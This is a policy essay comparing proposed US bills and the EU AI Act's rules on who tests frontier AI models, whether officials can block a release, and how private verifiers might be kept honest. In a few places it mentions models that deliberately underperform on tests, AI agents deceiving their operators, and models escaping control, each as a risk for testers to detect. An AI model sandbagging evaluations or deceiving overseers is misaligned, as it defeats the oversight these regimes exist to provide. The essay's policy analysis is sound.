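Under a licensing law, a developer has to wait for officials' approval before release. If officials have only a power to block, the release goes ahead unless they act, and they may have to defend that decision in court. American law already uses both arrangements. A company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. Two large companies that have notified the government of a merger can usually complete it once a waiting period ends, unless officials ask for more information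 or go to court.

Licensing is the stronger protection when officials are short of time or unsure of their evidence, since a model they have doubts about stays off the market. It is also more prone to abuse, because an administration that disliked a company could delay its application indefinitely without having to give a reason. A licensing law therefore needs deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

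Under the MONITOR Act, the government would control release, but government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the testing. (The FRONTIER Act, a third bill with no binding federal safety standards, also relies on them.) If the regulator told every verifier to run the same tests, the result would be much the same as if government staff ran them. If each verifier could design its own, developers would all need the same approval but could get it by passing different tests, and customers would again find it hard to compare the results. The SAFE AI Act does more to create a single test, because the same officials would write the standard and apply it.

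### Two proposals with less detail

In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards and update them as risks change. Government and third-party testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Earlier that year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill directing NIST's AI centre to develop voluntary testing standards, so the framework is a considerable move towards mandatory standards.

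Cantwell's framework doesn't specify who could stop a release. A committee aide said enforcement would be worked out in later discussions and might include civil or criminal penalties. Continuous testing could catch a model that becomes more dangerous when its developer connects it to new tools, which a single test before release could miss. But if the developer never has to stop and wait at a fixed point, its rivals have no obvious event to watch for.

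Three other senators have been negotiating a separate bill. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

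A duty of care is flexible, and courts have long experience applying it. On its own, though, it requires developers to be careful without specifying which test to use. The negotiators would need to add a common test, and they disagree about who should run it. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges".

None of these proposals is law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

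| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do about a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block it | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| Cantwell framework | Government and third parties | Undecided | Principles only, no bill text |
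| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Block it, subject to a court challenge | A long way from a deal in October |

The last entry relies on Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

### A mandatory test that can't stop a release

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law shows how much the power to block a release matters. The law would eventually require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, much like regime A, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to deploy, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

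*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the blueprint clause by clause. Khan finds the arrangement workable for most risks, because developers care about their reputations and could still face liability for severe harm. The arrangement is weakest for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo. The deadline adds to this weakness, because the test has least force when CAISI is busiest.

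To separate the two weaknesses, suppose that CAISI would recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time if it finished testing, that it finishes half its tests before the deadline, and that developers heed half its warnings. If these chances are independent, the blueprint would stop a dangerous model with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| | Release allowed when the deadline passes | Release waits for the test |
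|---|---|---|
| **CAISI can only advise** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **CAISI can block** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In this example, either reform alone doubles the chance of stopping the model, and both together quadruple it. The figures are invented, and real developers might heed more or fewer than half the warnings. The calculation also treats missed deadlines as bad luck, which probably makes the blueprint look more effective than it would be. A developer that expected an unfavourable result could submit its model when CAISI already had several others to test.

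Making every release wait also delays safe models. If one model in twenty is dangerous, the government holds up nineteen safe ones for each dangerous one, and the public goes without any benefits they would have brought. If the law required the tests, a pause like the UK institute's would hold up every developer, whereas under OpenAI's rule developers could release their models untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late, which seems a sensible compromise. The number of extensions would need a limit to keep the wait from becoming indefinite.

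Khan also grants that OpenAI has a respectable reason for denying CAISI a veto, which is to prevent a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. A right to challenge the decision in court, as in the Senate draft, answers some of this worry, but the details matter. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which *Politico* published in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the trigger as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

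Enforcement also depends heavily on who has to prove what, and when. If officials had to prove their case in court before they could stop a release, they would often lose or not try, because evidence about a new model is usually thin before release. If they could block the release first and give the company a quick hearing afterwards, the developer would face a few weeks of delay while the risk was uncertain, instead of everyone else being exposed to it.

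### Whether the government can do the testing

All these proposals assume that the government can find enough competent testers. Khan estimates that an early House draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. CAISI would struggle more to hire specialists, whom the companies pay far better, and to build computer systems cleared for classified work than to get computing power for the tests. Running a finished model costs much less than training one. OpenAI recommends the fast hiring rules that Congress gave the office in charge of semiconductor subsidies. Khan replies that these would speed up recruitment but not narrow the pay gap.

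Even the government's classified knowledge of weapons is hard to use. Staff at CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, need security clearances, and other agencies need a way to pass secret material to them. Khan thinks these arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

Some dangers have no good test. Khan points out that experts have no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk that people lose control of a system. This is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act, because officials can't enforce a limit on the growth of capabilities without measuring how fast they are growing. Definitions can also be slow to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

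These reasons support starting with the subjects officials can already test more than they support leaving testing to the companies. CAISI evaluates models with its existing staff and powers, but its results are only advisory. Companies would fight the results much harder if a bad one could block a launch.

The small number of developers also makes government testing more practical. The US government relies on private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, and argues that government testers could start sooner than a new industry of private assessors. Government testers would also be easier to keep independent, because the companies they tested wouldn't be paying them.

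That argument weakens as the number of tests grows. Each company trains many versions of its models, and a law that covers internal deployment, like the SAFE AI Act, requires officials to examine far more of them than a law that covers only public release. Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private testers might then be reasonable. The aide who described Cantwell's framework divided the work by subject, with national security experts testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons and outside specialists testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is compatible with a single standard if the public body writes the tests for both groups.

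### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when companies come to control the agency that regulates them, or shape its rules for their own benefit. The charge is worth answering because large companies can afford compliance departments and new ones often can't. Khan notes that a start-up faces the cost of audits and evaluations just as its models become good enough to count as frontier models.

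How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. A law that covers only the few most expensive models exempts nearly every start-up, and a company that can afford to train one of those models can probably afford to have it tested. The government could also pay for the tests. A low threshold combined with high fees would be a bigger threat to smaller rivals.

Khan is more worried about the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the frontier developers, using measurements they supply. Whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, so Congress could pass an even-handed statute and still end up with the industry's own standard, endorsed by the government. CAISI also needs to recruit former employees of the developers, because few others know how to do the job, and some of these recruits will expect to go back to the companies.

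Khan recommends some familiar remedies. The agency would publish its methods and have outsiders validate them, but the agency would keep the final say over their content. She also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a cooling-off period before staff move between the agency and the companies. The SAFE AI Act would station evaluators inside companies, which adds a further risk that after years there they may come to see things as the employees do. Rotating them regularly would reduce that risk.

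Anthropic's leaked draft suggests that capture could also work in the opposite direction from the one Sacks had in mind, by producing a rule too weak to constrain the company that wrote it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A demanding public standard would be a poor way to give a company that kind of favour.

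The alternatives to a government standard are at least as exposed to industry influence. A company that writes its own framework already controls the rules, and an auditor that depends on a few large clients has reason to please them. The risk of capture is a reason to choose carefully who writes the tests, but it doesn't favour letting developers set their own.

### Delay and emergency powers

Precautions against capture take time. To change a binding rule, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. Khan values this procedure because it limits private influence and lets companies plan, but a standard that takes a year to revise may lag well behind the models.

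Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most of its rules would apply from September 2028. The agency needs some of that time to hire staff and write the standard. Until then, developers would mostly go on testing as they do now, though a firm starting date would give each of them a reason to expect the others to prepare.

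The Secretary of Commerce could cover part of the gap by issuing emergency halting orders almost immediately. Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, relies on emergency powers alone. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he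 supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

An emergency power is useful before anyone has agreed on a standard, but it does little to bring developers to a common test, because it depends almost entirely on an official's judgement of one system at one moment. Officials may also act too late, since a company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but not a copy that somebody has stolen or that the company has published for download.

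Congress's timetable adds to the delay. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Schiff and Lieu would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. Since the White House has so far preferred voluntary standards, any bill that gives officials control over release will probably need substantial Republican support, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

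## The case for licensed private verifiers

Government standards go out of date because officials revise them slowly. Congress could instead set the required level of safety in law and license private verifiers to work out how to test for it. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier, and the verifiers would compete with different methods.

### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to a 2019 paper on "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes that companies must achieve and licenses private regulators. Each company must buy regulation from one of them, and a regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence. Their example was commercial drones, where an attacker might fool the AI with doctored inputs. A government could, for instance,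 cap the accident rate and let each private regulator decide how to keep its clients under the cap.

The first argument for applying this approach to frontier AI is that tests go out of date quickly. A verifier could replace an outdated benchmark within weeks, without the lengthy procedure an agency must follow. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification. In *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, he argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

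Competition among verifiers could also lead to better tests. Suppose nobody knows how to catch a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, and five verifiers try five methods. If one works, the others have to copy it or fall behind. A single agency with money for only one method would have to guess which to fund.

Private verifiers also avoid some problems of government testing. They can pay specialists closer to what AI companies pay. If one verifier has to suspend its work, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in 2026, developers can go to another. A hostile official would also find it harder to delay a company's models, because officials would not run the tests.

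But drone accidents happen often enough that a government can tell fairly soon from accident counts which private regulators are doing well. AI catastrophes are too rare to rank verifiers by, so whoever grants the licences has to judge the verifiers' methods directly, which is much of the work this design was supposed to spare the government.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, applies this design to AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

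The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
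| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

The auditor in the middle tier checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The verifier in the top tier judges whether the framework and the developer's implementation of it are good enough. A developer that followed a weak framework would therefore pass the audit but fail verification.

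A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach the top tier. A laboratory that spent $30 billion in three years but sold only $4 billion of services, perhaps because it kept its best models for its own use, would not need a verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so closing this gap would take another act of Congress.

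An applicant for a licence must give the Under Secretary a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan must also name any subcontractors and describe the staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe.

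That second finding may be impossible to make if "ensure" is read literally, since no known set of tests can ensure that a frontier model is safe. An Under Secretary who read the word that way would license nobody, while a looser reading would leave wide discretion over whom to license.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence or breaches its other duties, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, but it has a defence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

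### What counts as acceptable

Every verifier must apply the bill's goal of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this goal when its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

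This definition sets no fixed limit on danger. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss from each is $1 billion. If the first is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits and the second $500 million, only the first is acceptable, although they are equally dangerous. Economists often weigh costs and benefits this way, but the definition doesn't account for whether the people who would suffer from the disaster are the same people who enjoy the benefits. It also allows a company to offset a worrying test result by making an optimistic sales forecast.

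### What happens after a bad verdict

A verifier reports to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least once every six months. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

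The House text doesn't clearly require a very large developer to make the corrections. The developer can be penalized for failing to hire a verifier, give the verifier access, answer its reports or publish them, but the list of violations doesn't include failing to reach an acceptable level of safety. The Under Secretary's regulations must say when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill the gap, but the bill doesn't specify whether the developer or the verifier must act.

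The exception is when a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

The bill also doesn't require a verdict before each release. The verifier sets its own timetable within the six-month limit, so a developer could train and launch a model between two reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model, and the verifier must issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Both would often come after the model was on sale. But the duties cover internal use as well as release, and a verifier that works with a company all year should learn things that a tester with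 thirty days would miss. In remarks collected by Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised the bill because it would give outsiders real insight into the laboratories and their internal deployments.

The design would take about as long to start as a government standard. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. Developers would have a year from the first usable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules were due, developers could wait until late August 2028.

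### Trahan's revised version

Trahan has since revised the bill, which keeps the private verifiers and still has no binding federal safety standards. The main change that Hashim and colleagues report is that the new version leaves stronger state laws in force. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

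The change weakens one of the original selling points. When the sponsors introduced the July bill, Jay Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state regulations (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A developer could now face a federal verifier and a state's auditor in the same year. But even the July bill would not have made the tests themselves uniform.

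### One regime or one aim

Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without fixing a single testing method in statute. That description is fair, and it means the bill makes part of a testing regime binding and leaves the rest to the market. Every very large developer would have to use a licensed verifier, accept reports at least twice a year and answer them by fixed deadlines. Methods would differ between verifiers, and in practice the pass mark would too, because each verifier would have to estimate risks and benefits for itself.

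Suppose a company's model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster is below 2%. The Under Secretary has licensed two verifiers, Alder and Birch. Alder's plan relies on attacks by experts, much like regime A. Its staff spend 300 hours trying and failing to get the model to help with weapons, and they put the chance of disaster at 1%. Birch's plan relies on a safety case, as in regime B. Its staff read the training records, find that the company barely monitors the copies of the model that write its own code, and put the chance at 4%.

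| | Estimated chance of disaster | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 1% | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| **Birch** | 4% | $40 billion | Not acceptable |

Both verifiers have followed their approved plans carefully. They looked at different dangers, and with current science, no one can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 4% chance.

The company needs only one verifier. If it hires Alder, it gets a favourable report and Birch never sees the model. If it hires Birch, it has to publish Birch's unfavourable findings, but the July text does not prevent it from hiring Alder next time.

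The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, but the bill has no rule about which verdict prevails if the two conflict. In practice the Under Secretary would have to choose, because a verifier that approves an unacceptable model can lose its licence, as Alder could if Birch is right. Other verifiers would notice, and after several such decisions they might all apply much the same test. Courts often turn a vague standard such as "reasonable care" into usable rules in this way, but they have thousands of cases to work with, and the Under Secretary would have a handful of companies.

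A quicker route is to use the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill tells the Under Secretary to set. These could include a common core, such as the same weapons tests for every model with the results in the same form, and leave verifiers to compete on everything else. A hospital choosing between two models could then compare at least those results. The core would become outdated like any other official test, but it would be smaller than a full government standard and easier to revise.

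The market might also produce a single regime by itself. If every developer hired the same verifier, its methods would become the industry's standard without any official choosing them. The developers might have hired that verifier because it was the best or because it was the easiest to satisfy.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Competition among verifiers, which is meant to improve the tests, could make them worse if developers choose and pay their own verifiers. In most markets, competition improves a product because customers want a better one, but a developer buying verification may mainly want to pass. Verifiers would then have a reason to compete by being lenient.

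The small number of customers makes this more likely. If six developers divide their business equally among three verifiers, each verifier has two clients and would lose half its income if one left. The verifier would know this even if neither client threatened to leave.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied how a government might pay private regulators to resist such pressures. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt the strategies that have worked best, and found that a government could easily choose the wrong incentives. A bounty, which rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, fails because companies learn to adjust their conduct to their regulator's effort, which leaves regulators little reason to innovate. A better scheme, "vigilant incentives", pays the regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed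 unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the reward is $10 million and careful testing costs $2 million more than lazy testing. A company behaves safely if its verifier is careful and recklessly if its verifier is lazy. Under the bounty, neither verifier earns the reward, because the careful one is testing a safe company and the lazy one misses the dangers. The careful verifier therefore ends up $2 million worse off than the lazy one. Now suppose the government instead pays the reward by default and discovers 30% of the dangers that lazy verifiers miss.

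| | Careful verifier | Lazy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour** | −$2 million | $0 |
| **Payment unless the government finds a miss** | $8 million | $7 million |

Being careful now pays better, and would do so whenever the government discovered more than 20% of the misses.

The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule resembles the second scheme. A verifier keeps earning unless models it approved turn out to be unacceptable and it had not raised the alarm, but its income comes from the companies it checks. If being careful also carried a 40% chance of losing the client, a careful verifier would expect to earn only $4 million, and the government would have to discover more than 60% of misses to make lazy testing unprofitable. The threat of losing the whole licence lowers that figure. A verifier with three such clients would lose all three fees if a miss were discovered,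 so a discovery rate above 20% would again be enough.

So the reply to the objection depends mostly on how often the government finds out that a verifier was wrong. It can't wait for disasters to reveal the errors, and its main tool in the July bill is the power to order repeat assessments. The bill doesn't say how many it must order. If the Under Secretary never used the power, the government would discover almost none of the errors, and lenient verifiers would do well. Ordering another verifier or CAISI to repeat a random quarter of assessments each year would make the threat of getting caught more credible, provided that the second team could catch most of what the first had missed.

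### The rules on conflicts of interest

The bill would require the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. A senior person at the verifier would have to certify in each report that it is accurate and that the verifier has no conflicts. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read the final version first and press for a more favorable one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was competitive and the verifiers were independent.

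However, some of the strictest rules cover auditors, who check whether a large developer has followed its own framework. These rules should cover the licensed verifiers, whose judgement matters more. An auditor and the developer it audits cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The House text does not expressly ban such arrangements for verifiers and leaves the terms of their pay to regulations. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, has asked for clarification of some auditing provisions.

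A ban on paying by result would help, but verifiers would still have a reason to please the developers who decide whether to hire them again next year. The surest remedy is to take that choice away from the developer. The government could assign verifiers by lot, or rotate them every two years, and pay them from a levy on the companies. The July bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a second fee would not be a big change. Random assignment would weaken the commercial incentive to do good work, since a verifier couldn't win clients by its reputation. That drawback seems acceptable, because developers may prefer verifiers with a reputation for leniency.

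The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one disaster could cost far more than any verifier is worth. But the threat of being sued helps keep ordinary auditors careful, and without it the regime would have to rely mostly on licensing to keep verifiers careful.

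The grounds for revocation at least give verifiers a reason to be strict, because a verifier can lose its licence for approving a dangerous model and the bill contains no equivalent ground for rejecting a safe one. But verifiers also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since one known for false alarms will lose clients. Which incentive is stronger again depends on whether the government checks the verifiers' work.

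OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might back such a law because it takes safety seriously or because it expects to find a friendly verifier, and its support alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Audits without licences

A law can require audits without licensing the auditors. Illinois passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill that makes audits mandatory, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Mandatory audits are a real gain over voluntary ones, but it still matters who is qualified to audit and what standard they apply. The July FRONTIER Act would license auditors and have them measure companies against its definition of acceptable risk, however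 loose.

Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 would leave both questions to the market. It requires outside evaluators to assess a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk, but Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, predicted that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

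The example of the lazy verifier supports Bullock. An evaluator that has no licence to lose risks only its reputation if it misses a danger, and it has to please the companies that would profit from its leniency. A serious evaluator could still operate under Anthropic's draft, and a developer that wanted to reassure its customers might hire it. But the developer's rivals could hire a cheaper evaluator and advertise that they too had passed an independent audit.

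Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If lenient evaluators took over the market, federal officials could not correct it, and neither could Illinois, because the draft also displaces state laws on frontier AI.

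## The case for recognised codes and company-written frameworks

Most of the bills before Congress would leave officials a lot to decide before developers faced a common test. The European Union, California and New York have already passed laws that leave officials less to decide. The EU imposes a general duty on developers and recognises one convenient way to meet it. California and New York require each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. In both cases, lawmakers wanted to bring some order to testing without writing today's methods into law.

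### The European duty

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to CSIS, these are models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, plus any smaller ones designated by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Article 55* of the Act requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

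The list doesn't name a benchmark, a tester or a pass mark, so it won't easily go out of date. A developer that tested a 2028 model with 2025 methods would probably break the law, even if nobody had amended it. The drawback is that two careful developers could disagree about what the state of the art requires, and neither would know who was right until the Commission or a court decided.

### One easy way to comply

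Article 55 reduces this uncertainty by giving developers more than one way to show that they comply. The safest is to follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so officials assume it has met the legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to the duties that the standard covers, and no standard for these models seems to have appeared yet.

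Under the EU AI Act, a developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The same choice applies to the documentation and copyright duties that Article 53 places on developers of general-purpose models, including less capable ones.

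Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer did not test its model rigorously enough against attacks before release. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such testing, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption of conformity. If the developer had followed the code, it could point to a document the Commission has already judged adequate, though the Commission could still find its testing inadequate. If the developer had followed neither, it would have to explain its method in full and persuade the Commission that it works.

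In the two-firm example, that extra work has the same effect as a penalty for departing from the code. Suppose the code adopts regime A, neither firm gains anything from a mismatch, and proving that regime B is adequate would reduce Firm 2's payoff by half a unit. Firm 2 should then choose A if it is more than 50% confident that Firm 1 will, whereas without the extra work it would need to be more than 60% confident.

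The extra work can also lead a firm to join a common regime when it would rather have none. Suppose each firm gets 2.2 when the two use different regimes, before subtracting the burden of any extra work, and Firm 1 already uses A. Firm 2 gets 2 if it also uses A, and 2.2 minus that burden if it stays with B. It will join Firm 1 if the burden is more than 0.2, although it will then be slightly worse off than before the law.

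The best argument for this design is that a developer can still depart from the code if it accepts the extra work. If a statute required a particular testing regime, a developer with a better method would have to run the official tests as well, or wait for officials to change them. Under Article 55, it can use its own method immediately if it can justify the method in writing. If the method works, other developers can copy it and the next version of the code can adopt it. Developers whose alternative is merely convenient will often find it easier to sign the code.

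This depends on how the Commission treats developers that decline the code. Developers would have much less reason to sign if the Commission accepted every alternative with little scrutiny. But if it rejected every alternative, the code would become compulsory in practice, and the Act would no longer have a way to admit new methods.

### Who signed the code

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns the duties in Article 55. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral.

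xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It can use the code to show that it meets Article 55, but has to find other ways to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Nvidia is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Four of the six companies in the White House accord have therefore accepted the part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities.

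The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that decline to sign will not get that certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The second complaint has some merit, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outside evaluators. The code does, according to CSIS, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. When industry objected to this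 requirement during the drafting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Meta could therefore argue that thorough testing by its own staff is an adequate alternative. If the Commission agreed, Meta would avoid an expense that its rivals had accepted by signing, and some of them might reconsider. If the Commission insisted on outside evaluators, it would in effect be applying part of the code to a company that had rejected it. Other developers would learn from either decision how much weight the Commission gives the code.

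### What the Digital Omnibus removed

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the Commission had a stronger way to promote a code. It could approve the code through an implementing act, a measure it adopts under powers in the main law, and give it "general validity" across the Union. The original preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance. The Act did not specify what general validity would mean for a developer that had not signed, but approval would have shown every developer which regime the EU had chosen.

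The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, removed this power on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. It had already found the 2025 code adequate. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that has passed this assessment.

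Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission can still issue common rules through an implementing act, but only if nobody could finish a code by August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The code was finished in time, so the Commission would have to rely on a finding of inadequacy. To impose common rules on Meta, it would first have to reject the code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are following. It might do that if models advanced beyond what the code covers, but the power is of little use against one company that won't sign.

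The amendment fits the aim of keeping testing flexible. Since the Commission can no longer give the code general validity, the code has to attract developers by being useful and having well-known signatories.

### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a recall is the Act's toughest measure, which the Commission had not previously raised in public in connection with particular incidents.

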